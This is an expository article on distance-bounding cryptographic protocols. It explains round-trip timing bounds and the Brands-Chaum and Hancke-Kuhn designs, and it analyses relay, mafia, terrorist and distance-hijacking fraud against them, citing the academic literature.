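# Distance-bounding protocols and the formal limits of secure positioning

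## What a timed reply can prove about distance

Distance bounding lets one device set an upper limit on how far away another device is by sending it a challenge and timing the reply. The *verifier* sends the challenge, times the reply and decides whether to accept. The *prover* is the device whose distance is in question. Cryptographers developed the idea around 1990 to protect electronic identity cards. Engineers have since proposed it for car keys, door passes and contactless bank cards, and Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describes a related check for AI chips sold abroad. In every case, a remote party wants to know where a device is, and the person holding it may have a reason to lie.

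That last condition rules out most everyday ways of locating things. A GPS receiver calculates its own position from satellite signals and reports it, so the holder can alter the report or feed the receiver false signals. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, 2024) cites a working GPS spoofer that cost about $200 to build. Signal strength can also mislead, since a stronger transmitter appears nearer. *Security of Distance-Bounding* (Avoine, Bingöl and colleagues, 2017) also considers timing a single message one way, with the verifier recording when it sent the challenge and the prover reporting when it arrived. Both sides then need accurate, synchronised clocks, and a dishonest prover can report an earlier time. If the verifier times the whole round trip, it needs only its own clock, and the prover has no timestamp to falsify.

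### From time to distance

Let *d* be the distance between verifier and prover, *v* the speed of the fastest signal that anyone could use between them, and *p* the shortest time in which a device could turn a challenge into a reply. The challenge needs at least *d*/*v* to reach the prover, the prover needs at least *p* to respond, and the reply needs at least *d*/*v* to come back. The measured round-trip time *t* therefore satisfies

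*t* ≥ 2*d*/*v* + *p*,

and solving for the distance gives

*d* ≤ *v*(*t* − *p*)/2.

The right-hand side is the *distance bound*. The division by two is easy to forget when converting units. Radio waves in air travel at very nearly the speed of light in vacuum, about 300,000 km/s or 30 cm per nanosecond. Because the signal covers the path twice, each nanosecond of round-trip time corresponds to 15 cm of distance. Light in optical fibre travels more slowly, at about 200,000 km/s.

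| Round-trip time | Distance at 300,000 km/s (radio, vacuum) | Distance at 200,000 km/s (fibre) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 nanosecond | 15 cm | 10 cm |
| 1 microsecond | 150 m | 100 m |
| 1 millisecond | 150 km | 100 km |

Which column applies depends on the medium a cheat could use, not the one that carries the honest signal. Suppose a reply over the internet takes 20 milliseconds. The prover is within 2,000 km if the signal travels at fibre speed, or within 3,000 km if it travels at vacuum speed. A dishonest holder 2,800 km away with a direct radio path could return the reply in under 19 milliseconds, so the 2,000 km limit would be wrong. Only the vacuum limit is physically impossible to beat, as IAPS points out, but using it may make honest devices on ordinary networks look too far away.

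Sound is a more extreme case. It takes about 29 milliseconds to cross 10 metres of air, so a verifier can time it with a cheap clock. But if the verifier allows 29 milliseconds for a spoken or ultrasonic reply, an attacker can put a small loudspeaker beside the verifier and fetch the answer by radio from a prover more than 4,000 km away. Avoine and colleagues therefore repeat an older design rule that timed messages should travel as close to the speed of light as possible.

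The verifier must be equally cautious about the processing time *p*, which has to be the least time that *any* device could take, including one the attacker has built for speed. If the verifier subtracts 1 millisecond for processing and the attacker's hardware needs only 0.2, the signal has an extra 0.8 milliseconds to travel, so the attacker can be 120 km farther away than the bound indicates. Setting *p* to zero is always safe, but it makes the bound useless for slow devices. If a smart card takes 100 milliseconds to compute its answer, the bound is at least 15,000 km, however close the card is.

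Even with *v* and *p* chosen well, the formula gives only an upper bound, because a device can wait before it answers, and a delayed reply looks the same as one from farther away. Networks also add delay when no one is cheating. IAPS gives the example of a packet from Moscow to New York that is routed through Stockholm, Munich and Helsinki and covers 11,050 km, although the cities are about 7,500 km apart. A round trip along that route takes at least 110 milliseconds in fibre, so the vacuum-speed bound exceeds 16,500 km, which is correct but useless for most purposes. A prover cannot make itself seem closer than it is, because it cannot answer a challenge before the challenge arrives.

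### Tying the reply to a challenge and a key

A timed reply limits how far away the prover can be only if the prover must see the challenge before answering. Suppose a prover is 3,000 km away and its honest reply would take 20 milliseconds, the minimum for that distance. If it knows the challenge in advance, it can send the answer 15 milliseconds early. The verifier then measures 5 milliseconds and concludes that the prover is within 750 km. To prevent this, the verifier sends a *nonce*, a new random number used only once, and accepts only a reply that depends on it. A prover that answers early must guess, and if the nonce has *k* random bits, its chance of being right is 1 in 2^*k*.

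The simplest reply is to send the nonce straight back. In the Echo protocol, an early scheme for checking location claims, the verifier sends a nonce by radio and the prover returns it by ultrasound. A timely reply shows that something within range returned the nonce, but it doesn't identify the sender, because any device can repeat a number. Chung and Lee (2018), in *Impersonation with the Echo Protocol*, showed how an attacker can exploit this. While a genuine prover passes the location check, an eavesdropper learns the name it uses. The eavesdropper then sends the verifier a request under that name, perhaps to open a door, and the verifier grants it. The distance measurement was correct, but the verifier had no way to connect it with whoever sent the next message.

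Two standard tools tie a reply to the prover through a secret that outsiders don't have. A *message authentication code* is a short tag computed from a message and a secret key that the prover and verifier share, so only someone with the key can produce or check it. With a *digital signature*, the prover signs with a private key that it never discloses, and anybody can check the result with the matching public key. Because the verifier also holds the shared key, it could have produced the tag itself, so the tag can't prove to a third party that the prover made it. A signature avoids this problem but usually takes more computation. With either tool, the authenticated message has to include the nonce, or an attacker could record an old reply and play it back.

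Computation is a problem because it happens while the clock runs. Avoine and colleagues consider a smart token that usually takes 100 milliseconds to encrypt or sign something, but whose timing varies by 0.1%. That is 0.1 milliseconds, or 15 km of distance, which is far too coarse for a door or a shop counter. (The survey prints 30,000 km, apparently a slip for the 30,000 metres light covers one way in that time.) Designers therefore keep slow cryptography out of the *timed phase*, the part of the protocol that runs against the clock, and have the prover answer there with something it can produce almost instantly.

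The verifier still has to confirm that the quick answers came from the holder of the key, and one tool for this is a *commitment*. The prover sends the verifier a sealed value, typically as a cryptographic hash of the value and some random bits. The verifier cannot read the value until the prover reveals it, and can then detect any change. The prover can therefore fix its secret choices before the timed exchange and authenticate them afterwards, as in the protocol that Stefan Brands and David Chaum presented in 1993.

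### Relay attacks

Secret-key cryptography can show that the right key was used, but not that the key is nearby. Work on distance bounding began with this gap. In 1976 the mathematician John Conway described how a player who knows nothing of chess can hold her own against two grandmasters by post. She plays white against one and black against the other, and copies each one's moves into the other game. She either wins one game or draws both. Neither grandmaster can tell from the moves, because each is really playing the other.

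Eleven years later, Desmedt, Goutier and Bengio applied the trick to identification schemes in *Special Uses and Abuses of the Fiat-Shamir Passport Protocol*. They attacked Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir's method for proving who you are without revealing your secret. In its basic form, Alice's card holds a secret number *s*, and the verifier can work out *s*² modulo *n*, where *n* is a large number whose factors only the issuer knows. The card picks a random *r* and sends *r*², and the verifier sends back a random bit. The card answers *r* if the bit is 0 and *r* times *s* if it is 1, and the verifier squares the answer to check it. An impostor without *s* passes each round with probability one half, so the chance of passing twenty rounds is about one in a million. An onlooker learns nothing that would help them impersonate Alice later. The New York Times quoted Shamir as saying that he could go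 to a Mafia-owned store a million times and the owners still could not pass themselves off as him.

Desmedt and his co-authors imagined a customer paying with such a card in a Mafia-owned restaurant. Meanwhile, an accomplice of the owner, carrying a fake card with a hidden radio, chooses a diamond at a jeweller's. The jeweller's terminal sends its random bit to the fake card, which relays it by radio to the restaurant's terminal, which sends it to the customer's real card. The real card's correct answer travels back along the same path. After enough rounds, the jeweller is certain that the customer is standing in the shop, even though nobody has broken any cryptography or learned *s*.

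Bengio, Brassard and colleagues (1991), in *Secure Implementation of Identification Systems*, considered making the verifier identify itself as well, a remedy that many people had suggested. It doesn't help, because the conspirators can forward those messages too. But the attack must happen in real time, because once the customer's card has left the restaurant's terminal, the recorded answers are useless against new challenges. Bengio and colleagues therefore proposed shutting the card in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio, while it answers. Thomas Beth and Desmedt had meanwhile suggested timing the exchange to check for the delay that the radio link causes.

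Forwarding messages between a verifier and a distant prover so that the prover seems near is a *relay attack*. *Mafia fraud* is the case in which an outsider makes an honest, distant prover appear close. Avoine, Bingöl and colleagues, in *A Framework for Analyzing RFID Distance Bounding Protocols* (2010), give an everyday version. A thief stands at a shop till with a phone that imitates a contactless card, while a partner in the changing room of a swimming pool scans the lockers until one of them turns out to contain a real card. The two phones relay the till's questions and the card's answers, and the swimmer pays. (When the distant cardholder is in on the scheme, the attack is called *terrorist fraud* and needs further defences.)

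In *distance fraud*, a dishonest prover acting alone makes itself appear closer than it is. An example from the same framework is a person under home confinement who wants to go out while the monitoring unit still registers their electronic ankle bracelet as being at home.

Against distance fraud, the verifier relies on an unpredictable challenge, which stops the bracelet from answering early. Against mafia fraud, it also relies on the key, which means the challenge has to travel to the real card in the locker and back. The extra time is small but measurable. In a 2005 demonstration, Gerhard Hancke relayed a contactless card's messages over a 50-metre radio link, which adds a third of a microsecond to the round trip even if the attacker's electronics add no delay. Ordinary timeouts are far too long to detect this. According to Avoine and colleagues, the contactless-card standard ISO 14443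 lets a card ask the reader to wait for up to 4.949 seconds, long enough for light to make a round trip to a card almost twice as far away as the Moon.

### Within a distance, at a point, outside a region

People who ask "where is the device?" may want any of three quite different assurances, and a timed reply serves them unequally well.

A single exchange directly establishes that the responding device is within a given distance. Avoine and colleagues define distance bounding as authentication plus a check that the prover is no farther away than a set limit. They call a protocol *sound* if the verifier almost always rejects a prover that is illegitimate or too far away, and *correct* if it almost always accepts a legitimate one nearby when nobody is attacking. The guarantee applies to whichever device used the key. If a relay operates entirely within the permitted distance, with the real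 card two metres from the till and the thief one metre from the till, the protocol will accept, and by its own definition it should. If someone has copied the key into a second device, the bound applies to whichever copy answered.

The same measurement can prove that a device is outside a forbidden region if the verifier is in the right place. Let *L* be the distance from the verifier to the nearest point of the region. A distance bound smaller than *L* excludes the whole region. Seoul and Qingdao are about 600 km apart, so a verifier in Seoul can exclude Qingdao if the reply arrives in under 4 milliseconds, even assuming that signals travel at the vacuum speed of light and the device takes no time to process them. For Gdansk and Kaliningrad, about 100 km apart, the limit is 0.67 milliseconds. Excluding the surrounding territory requires a tighter limit, set by the nearest stretch of border.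 A reply that misses the limit does not show whether the device is inside or outside the region. A verifier in Qingdao cannot prove that a device is elsewhere by observing that it answers slowly, because a device in the next building can answer slowly too.

Proving that a device is at a particular point requires much more than bounding its distance. A prompt reply to one verifier shows only that the device is somewhere inside a circle around that verifier. To establish a position, several verifiers have to measure from different sides and combine their bounds. Even then, the prover can delay its reply to each verifier by a different amount, and the round-trip times don't show whether the same device answered all of them.

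## How distance-bounding protocols work

In *Distance-Bounding Protocols*, Brands and Chaum (1994) reduced the timed phase to single-bit questions that the prover can answer with almost no computation. They put the slow cryptography before and after this phase. Many later designs build on their protocol, often through the one Hancke and Kuhn (2005) devised for contactless cards and tags in *An RFID Distance Bounding Protocol*.

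### Brands and Chaum: commit, answer, sign

The prover has a private signing key, and both sides know the number of rounds, *n*. The replies use XOR, an operation on two bits that gives 0 if they are equal and 1 if they differ. In the version that Avoine and colleagues analyse, the exchange runs like this:

1. The prover picks *n* random bits, *m*₁ to *m*ₙ, and sends the verifier a commitment to them.
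2. In round *i*, the verifier picks a random challenge bit *c*ᵢ, starts its timer and sends the bit. The prover immediately returns *r*ᵢ = *c*ᵢ XOR *m*ᵢ, and the verifier stops the timer.
3. After *n* rounds, the prover opens the commitment and signs the transcript, which is the list of all the challenges it received and all the replies it sent.
4. The verifier accepts if every reply was correct and on time, the revealed bits match the commitment, and the signature fits the transcript that the verifier itself recorded.

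If the committed bits are 1011 and the challenges are 0110, for example, the replies are 1101.

Hancke and Kuhn describe how a dishonest prover could cheat every time without the commitment. The distant prover sends a random bit *r*ᵢ before the challenge *c*ᵢ arrives. Once it has seen *c*ᵢ, it calculates the *m*ᵢ that would have made its reply correct, which is *r*ᵢ XOR *c*ᵢ. At the end it reveals these invented bits and signs a transcript that contains no errors. The commitment prevents this by fixing the *m* bits before the first challenge, so an early reply is right only if the prover guesses the challenge.

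The XOR makes each reply depend on the challenge, so a dishonest prover cannot reply early without guessing. Hancke and Kuhn also describe a simpler variant in which the prover answers each challenge with the next bit of a random string, regardless of the challenge, and authenticates both strings afterwards. This still stops outsiders. To collect the replies in advance, they would have to send the prover guessed challenges, and any wrong guess would show up in the final message. But a dishonest prover can send the whole string early because it doesn't depend on the challenges. The variant is therefore suitable only if the verifier trusts the prover.

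If the prover signed nothing, a stranger standing beside the verifier could pick their own *m* bits and complete the protocol honestly, just as any device can answer in the Echo protocol. Signing only the *m* bits would still leave the protocol open to attack. An attacker in contact with a distant card could first run all *n* rounds with it, using invented challenges. Each reply would reveal *m*ᵢ, and with it the correct answer to either challenge. The attacker could then answer the verifier correctly and on time, and pass on the card's genuine signature. If the signature covers the challenges too, the card has signed the invented ones, and the verifier finds that they differ from its own.

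In *Distance Bounding Protocols*, Meadows, Poovendran and colleagues describe another danger when the prover sends a quick unsigned reply first and authenticates itself later. An attacker can let an honest prover answer the timed challenges, then block its final message and substitute one signed with the attacker's own key. Meadows and colleagues say the commitment prevents this, though researchers showed in 2012 that a distant attacker can still exploit an honest prover near the verifier.

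An eavesdropper who replays the commitment, replies and signature from a recorded run passes only if the verifier chooses the same *n* challenges again, which has a 1 in 2^*n* chance of happening.

Brands and Chaum's exchange uses single bits because a dishonest prover can exploit longer messages. If the reply is a packet of many bits, the prover can start transmitting guesses for some of them before it has the information to answer. In *So Near and Yet So Far*, Clulow, Hancke and colleagues (2006) found that three proposed protocols were vulnerable to this kind of guessing.

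### Hancke and Kuhn: two registers and no signature

A contactless tag has no battery, so it draws power from the reader's radio field. The reader also supplies the tag's clock signal, which an attacker's reader could speed up. Hancke and Kuhn assumed that the tag needs several milliseconds to compute a keyed function, while the system can tolerate variations of only tens of nanoseconds in the reply time. Their protocol drops the commitment and the signature, and the tag prepares all its possible answers before the reader starts timing.

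The prover and verifier share a secret key *K*. In the fuller version of the protocol:

1. Each side sends the other a nonce.
2. Both sides feed the key and the two nonces into a *pseudorandom function*, whose output looks random to anyone without the key. They take 2*n* bits of output, and put the first *n* in register 0 and the rest in register 1.
3. In round *i*, the verifier sends a random challenge bit. The prover replies with bit *i* of register 0 if the challenge is 0, or bit *i* of register 1 if it is 1. It erases the bit it did not use.
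4. The verifier compares the replies with its own copy of the registers and checks the times.

The protocol has no closing message. A correct reply is evidence that the sender has the key, because only someone with the key could have filled the registers. Looking up one of two stored bits takes a few logic gates and no clock signal, so an attacker cannot get the reply sooner by speeding up the clock.

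The prover's nonce prevents an attacker from learning every register bit by running the protocol twice with the tag. Without it, the attacker could send the tag the verifier's nonce, complete the rounds with one set of challenges, then send the same nonce again and complete them with the opposite set. The tag would fill its registers identically both times, so the two runs together would reveal every bit. With a new prover's nonce, the second run produces different registers and the attacker gains nothing from it. Hancke and Kuhn's basic version omits this nonce and relies on the tag to detect a clock running at twice the normal speed, so that two runs cannot fit into the time the verifier allows for one.

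Meadows and colleagues note that Hancke and Kuhn's protocol requires the prover and verifier to share a key before the timed phase. Brands and Chaum's design is more flexible in this respect because it uses the key only at the end. A verifier looking for its nearest neighbour could therefore measure several devices first and arrange a key with just one of them.

### The attacker's chances

In mafia fraud against Brands and Chaum's protocol, the attacker can question the distant prover in advance with guessed challenges, a strategy that Avoine and colleagues call *pre-ask*. This yields every *m* bit, but the prover's signature will be valid only if all *n* guessed challenges match the verifier's. Alternatively, the attacker can guess the replies, note down the verifier's challenges and put them to the prover afterwards (*post-ask*). The prover then signs the right challenges, but also the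 right replies, which must match the ones that the attacker guessed. Each round costs one guess between two equally likely bits either way, so the chance of success is

(1/2)^*n*.

A dishonest prover acting alone has the same chance, since the commitment leaves it to guess each challenge.

Post-asking does not work against Hancke and Kuhn's protocol, because there is no signature to collect. Pre-asking works better, because the verifier never sees the attacker's wrong guesses at its challenges. The table uses the eight-bit registers and the verifier's challenges from Hancke and Kuhn's illustration, and adds an attacker who has queried the tag beforehand.

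| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Register 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Attacker's early challenge | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Tag's reply to attacker | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Verifier's challenge | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct reply | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

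In rounds 1, 4, 5 and 7 the attacker asked the same question as the verifier and has the right answer. In the other four rounds the attacker holds a bit from the wrong register, which says nothing about the right one, and has to guess. On average, the early challenge matches in half the rounds, and a guess succeeds in half of the rest. The chance per round is therefore 1/2 + (1/2 × 1/2) = 3/4, and over the whole protocol it is

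(3/4)^*n*.

The difference grows quickly with the number of rounds. With 32 rounds, an attacker defeats Brands and Chaum's protocol about once in 4.3 billion attempts and Hancke and Kuhn's about once in 10,000. If a door reader allows one attempt per second, 10,000 attempts take less than three hours. To bring the attacker's chance below one in a million, Brands and Chaum's protocol needs 20 rounds and Hancke and Kuhn's needs 49. Hancke and Kuhn write that theirs needs "about twice as many" rounds, but the ratio is closer to 2.4.

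A dishonest prover's chance of committing distance fraud against the Hancke–Kuhn protocol is also (3/4)^*n*, but for a different reason. The prover knows both registers, and in about half the rounds they hold the same bit. In those rounds it can safely send that bit before the challenge arrives, and in the rest it guesses.

That figure holds only if the prover cannot influence what the registers contain. If the verifier sends its nonce first, a dishonest prover with fast hardware can try many nonces, compute the registers for each, and use the nonce that makes them most alike. With 32 rounds and a million tries, it will almost certainly find registers that differ in four places or fewer. Its chance of success is then at least 1 in 16, instead of 1 in 10,000. Hancke and Kuhn let the two sides send their nonces in either order and allow predictable ones, such as counters, but both allowances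 make this attack possible. To prevent it, the prover should send its nonce first, and the verifier should answer with one that the prover could not have predicted.

A protocol's security also depends on its choice of pseudorandom function. In *Survey of Distance Bounding Protocols and Threats*, Brelurut, Gerault and Lafourcade apply a trick due to Ioana Boureanu and others to protocols that split the function's output into registers. They construct a function that behaves normally unless the prover's nonce has one special value, in which case it outputs the same *n* bits twice. The two registers are then identical, so a prover who knows the special value can send every reply early. The function still counts as pseudorandom because the definition only considers attackers who don't have the key, and the prover has it. Nobody would choose such a function by accident, but the example shows that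 a security proof for the protocol has to assume more about the function than pseudorandomness.

### Allowing for noise

In the protocol described so far, the verifier rejects the prover after a single wrong bit. But fast radio pulses are sensitive to interference, and the usual methods of detecting errors and retransmitting would spoil the timing. If noise corrupts 1% of replies, an honest prover gets through 49 rounds without an error only 61% of the time.

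The simplest remedy is to accept a prover that gets at least *n* − *e* of the *n* rounds right. Let *q* be the attacker's chance of answering a single round correctly. The attacker now passes with probability

*P* = Σ C(*n*, *j*) × (1 − *q*)^*j* × *q*^(*n* − *j*), summed over *j* = 0, 1, …, *e*.

Here *j* is the number of wrong replies, and C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose the *j* rounds in which they occur. Replacing *q* in the formula with the probability that noise leaves a reply intact gives an honest prover's chance of acceptance.

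Take Hancke and Kuhn's protocol with 10 rounds, and suppose noise corrupts 5% of replies. If the verifier insists on 10 correct replies, an attacker passes with probability (3/4)^10, or 5.6%, but the verifier rejects 40% of honest provers. If it accepts one wrong reply, it rejects only 8.6% of honest provers. The attacker's chance rises to

(3/4)^10 + 10 × (1/4) × (3/4)^9 = 24.4%.

The verifier can restore the lost security by running more rounds. The next table gives the number of rounds needed to keep an attacker's chance of success below one in a million. The last column applies to Hancke and Kuhn's protocol at the stated number of rounds, when noise corrupts 1% of replies.

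| Wrong replies allowed | Rounds if attacker's chance is 1/2 per round | Rounds if attacker's chance is 3/4 per round | Honest provers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 49 | 39% |
| 1 | 25 | 59 | 12% |
| 2 | 29 | 68 | 3.1% |
| 3 | 33 | 76 | 0.7% |

These figures assume that the attacker experiences no noise. Avoine and colleagues recommend that assumption as the worst case, since the attacker can then use the whole error allowance for wrong guesses. The assumption also makes the noise estimate important, because an underestimate causes the verifier to reject honest provers and an overestimate allows attackers more wrong guesses.

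In Hancke and Kuhn's protocol, the verifier can count errors because each round is independent. Half the time, a corrupted challenge still produces the correct reply, because both registers hold the same bit. In Brands and Chaum's protocol, a corrupted challenge always produces a wrong reply. Any corrupted bit also leaves the two sides with different transcripts, so the signature check fails. To avoid this, the prover can send its own copy of the challenges and replies with the signature. The verifier checks the signature against that copy, then counts how often the copy differs from its own record. But the extra 2*n* bits have to travel over a slower, reliable channel, which Hancke and Kuhn give as a reason for preferring their own design when there is noise. Another method uses an error-correcting code to expand a shorter random string into the *n* bits of the timed phase, which lets the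 verifier correct a limited number of wrong bits. Security then depends on the length of the original string, so the added rounds improve reliability but not security.

### Signature, memory or more rounds

Brands and Chaum's protocol needs its closing signature, and Hancke and Kuhn's can't reduce an attacker's chance of success to 1/2 per round without one. A short calculation shows why. Take any protocol with single-bit replies and no closing message, in which each reply depends only on the current challenge. In every round, the prover has one answer ready for challenge 0 and one for challenge 1. Let *s* be the probability that the two are equal.

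If the two possible answers are equal with probability *s*, a dishonest prover who replies early succeeds with probability (1 + *s*)/2, because it is certain to succeed when the answers are equal and has an even chance when they differ. An outsider who pre-asks has the right answer half the time. Otherwise, the outsider knows the answer to the wrong challenge and can guess that the right answer is the same or different, whichever is more likely. The outsider's chance of success is therefore 1/2 plus half the larger of *s* and 1 − *s*.

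In Brands and Chaum's protocol the two answers are always opposite, so *s* = 0. This is ideal against a dishonest prover, whose chance of success is 1/2. But an outsider who has seen one answer knows the other, and would always succeed if the protocol had no signature. In Hancke and Kuhn's protocol *s* = 1/2, and both chances are 3/4. The outsider's chance is at least 3/4 for any value of *s*, and the two chances always add up to at least 3/2. Avoine and colleagues report this limit from work by Orhun Kara and others, who also found that the outsider's minimum falls to 5/8 if each reply depends on the previous challenge as well as the current one.

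In Gildas Avoine and Aslan Tchamkerten's protocol, each reply depends on all the challenges so far. The prover and verifier use the key and nonces to fill a binary tree with random bits. Each challenge selects the left or right branch, and the reply is the bit at the node it leads to. An outsider who queries the prover in advance learns the bits along only one path through the tree. As soon as the verifier's challenge departs from that path, the outsider has to guess every remaining reply.

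The chance that this first happens in round *i* is 1/2^*i*, and the outsider must then guess *n* − *i* + 1 replies, which gives a combined probability of 1/2^(*n* + 1) whatever *i* is. Adding up the *n* possible rounds, and the 1/2^*n* chance that the paths never part, gives

(*n*/2 + 1) × (1/2)^*n*.

That is close to Brands and Chaum's figure and requires no signature, but the tree doubles in size with each round. A tree for 32 rounds takes more than a gigabyte, which is more than a tag can store. Designers can instead use a series of small trees. Trees of depth one are the same as Hancke and Kuhn's registers, and deeper trees need fewer rounds but more memory.

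The table below applies the survey's formulas to a noise-free channel, with the chance of mafia fraud below one in a million. It includes Swiss-knife, a 2008 protocol that combines two registers with a final authentication message.

| Design | Closing message | Timed rounds | Prover's memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brands-Chaum | Yes | 20 | 40 bits |
| Swiss-knife | Yes | 20 | 60 bits and two nonces |
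| Single tree | No | 24 | 33.5 million bits |
| Nine trees of depth four | No | 36 | 270 bits |
| Hancke-Kuhn | No | 49 | 98 bits |

A phone or server that already signs messages loses little by using a closing message. For a passive tag, producing the signature may take far more work than 29 additional one-bit rounds. The prover must also send a commitment and a signature over the ordinary channel, both much longer than *n* bits, whereas the two sides in Hancke and Kuhn's protocol exchange only two nonces.

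Other methods also reduce the number of rounds, but each has a drawback. If the verifier chooses among three challenge symbols and the prover answers with one of three, an outsider's chance per round falls to 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/3) = 5/9, and 24 rounds are enough, but the hardware must distinguish three signals at full speed. Chong Hee Kim and Avoine proposed making some challenges predictable to anyone with the key. A prover that receives an unexpected challenge detects that someone is pre-asking and answers at random from then on. But a dishonest prover can also predict those challenges and answer them early, so the protocol is stronger against outsiders and weaker against the device's owner. Swiss-knife also protects better against outsiders than against dishonest provers. Over its 20 rounds, an outsider has a one in a million chance of success, while a dishonest prover who replies early succeeds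 about once in 300 attempts.

Avoine and colleagues compared twelve protocols, and variants of some of them, on seven criteria, including resistance to each kind of fraud, memory and the number of bits exchanged. They kept only the designs that no other design beat overall. These included Brands and Chaum's protocol, which is the oldest of the twelve, Swiss-knife and Poulidor, but not Hancke and Kuhn's protocol. Poulidor is related to the tree protocol, but its branches rejoin, so the prover needs only 4*n* bits of memory.

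That result depends on ignoring noise and on treating 2*n* and 4*n* bits of memory as equally good because both grow in proportion to the number of rounds. In a tree or in Poulidor, one corrupted challenge can send the prover down a different branch from the verifier, and the replies that follow may no longer match. According to the survey, these designs seem harder to adapt to noise. In Hancke and Kuhn's protocol, a corrupted bit affects only one round, which is a good reason to choose it for a cheap tag on a poor radio link, even though it needs more rounds.

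## Provers who help accomplices or exploit bystanders

The Brands-Chaum and Hancke-Kuhn protocols resist both a distant prover working alone and an outsider who exploits an honest card. Neither resists a distant prover with an accomplice near the verifier. The Brands-Chaum protocol can also fail when the nearby device belongs to an honest person who is unaware of the attack.

### Lending the answers and keeping the key

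In terrorist fraud, a distant prover helps an accomplice near the verifier to pass without handing over its long-term key. *Distance-Bounding Proof of Knowledge Protocols to Avoid Terrorist Fraud Attacks* (Bussard and Bagga, 2004) describes a researcher whose phone unlocks the door of a confidential laboratory. The researcher is elsewhere and wants to let a friend in, but sending the friend the phone's secret key would let the friend open the door at any time.

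A prover can easily help an accomplice cheat Hancke and Kuhn's protocol. Suppose the owner of a distant phone wants a friend to be able to open a door that the phone unlocks. The friend relays the two nonces between the door and the phone, and the phone fills both registers and sends them to the friend. This happens before the timed phase, so the phone's distance doesn't matter. For 49 rounds the phone sends 98 bits, and the friend, standing at the door, looks up each answer as the challenge arrives. The registers reveal nothing about the key, and the friend can't reuse them because the nonces will be different next time.

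In Brands and Chaum's protocol, the phone sends the friend its commitment and the *m* bits. The friend answers each challenge immediately, then reports the challenges to the phone, which signs the transcript. The friend keeps only a signature on one past session. Both attacks always succeed, however many rounds the verifier runs.

### Making the replies give the key away

Bussard and Bagga proposed linking the two possible answers in each round to the long-term key, so that anyone who knows both also knows part of the key. In the simplest example, the prover picks a string of random bits, *k*, and XORs it with its key *x* to get a second string, *e*. It answers challenge 0 from *k* and challenge 1 from *e*.

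| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key *x* | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Random bits *k* | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Encrypted key *e* | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Challenge | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Reply | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The verifier sees only one bit of each pair, which is random on its own, so it learns nothing about the key. The friend at the door cannot predict the challenges, so he or she needs both strings. XORing them gives the key, 1011.

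A dishonest prover might fill the two strings with unrelated bits instead. To prevent this, the protocol requires the prover to commit to every bit of *k* and *e* beforehand and later open the commitments for the bits it has revealed. The prover then proves that the committed strings combine into the private key matching its public key, using a zero-knowledge proof that discloses nothing else. Bussard and Bagga calculated that a lone dishonest prover and a helped accomplice would each have a 1 in 2^*m* chance of succeeding over *m* rounds.

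The figure for the lone prover was too low. In the XOR example, the two strings agree wherever the key bit is 0, so the prover can answer those rounds early without guessing. Boureanu and Vaudenay (2015) report in *Challenges in Distance-Bounding* that Bay and others completely broke the protocol in 2012, and that the best attacks succeed with probability 1 for both distance fraud and terrorist fraud.

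The link to the key can fail in Bussard and Bagga's concrete version, where *e* = *ux* − *k* modulo *p* − 1, *p* is a public prime, and the prover chooses and announces the number *u*. Adding *k* and *e* normally gives *ux*, which reveals the key *x*. But if the verifier accepts *u* = 0, the sum is 0 for every key, so an accomplice can hold both strings without learning anything about the key. The prover can also set both strings to zero and send every reply early. Banning 0 isn't enough, because the scheme's keys are always odd, so *u* = (*p* − 1)/2 also gives the same sum for every key.

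Linking replies to the key can also endanger honest provers. Brelurut and colleagues describe an attack on the plain XOR design when it has no closing message. An outsider flips only one challenge bit on its way to an honest card, which then answers from the other string. If the reader still accepts, the two strings agree in that round and the key bit is 0. If it rejects, the key bit is 1. On a noise-free channel, the attacker can recover a 128-bit key in 128 such sessions. According to *Comparing Distance Bounding Protocols* (2015), Avoine, Lauradoux and Martin showed that splitting the key into two shares is insufficient and that designers should use three. With three shares, learning whether two of them match does not reveal anything about the key bit.

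The accomplice doesn't need a perfect set of answers. Suppose a protocol has 256 rounds, one for each key bit, and the verifier tolerates 20 wrong replies because of noise. In 80 rounds, the prover replaces one of the two answers with a random bit before giving them to the accomplice. The verifier asks for the altered answer half the time, and the random bit is wrong in half of those cases. The accomplice therefore makes 20 errors on average and passes more than half of its attempts. The accomplice still lacks 80 bits of the key, and 2^80 combinations are too many to try. Gerhard Hancke showed in 2012 that almost all the protocols in Boureanu and Vaudenay's comparison are vulnerable to terrorist fraud once they tolerate noise.

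Some later designs let the accomplice gain something less valuable than the key. In SPADE, which Bultel, Gambs and colleagues (2016) presented in *A Prover-Anonymous and Terrorist-Fraud Resistant Distance-Bounding Protocol*, the prover first signs a random number, then encrypts the number and signature and sends them to the verifier. The two registers together reveal that number. An accomplice who has both registers can replay the opening message in later sessions and work out the new answers, so a prover who helps once lets the accomplice authenticate again without further help.

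### Borrowing an honest neighbour's replies

Cremers and three co-authors identified an attack that needs no accomplice. In *distance hijacking*, a distant dishonest prover exploits honest provers near the verifier, who do not cooperate, to appear close. Cremers, Rasmussen and colleagues (2012), in *Distance Hijacking Attacks on Distance Bounding Protocols*, imagine an attacker in a van outside a secure building, with a stolen smartcard and a powerful antenna. The building's mainframe accepts wireless log-ins only from people inside. If it checks this with Brands and Chaum's protocol, the attacker waits for an employee to log in:

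1. The employee's terminal sends its commitment, and the attacker lets it through.
2. The mainframe sends its timed challenges and the terminal answers them from inside the building. So far, the mainframe has no cryptographic evidence of who is answering.
3. The terminal opens its commitment and signs the transcript. The attacker jams this message at the mainframe but reads it.
4. The attacker sends the same opening and the same transcript, signed with the stolen card's key.
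5. The mainframe finds that the times, replies, commitment and signature are all correct, and concludes that the stolen card is in the building.

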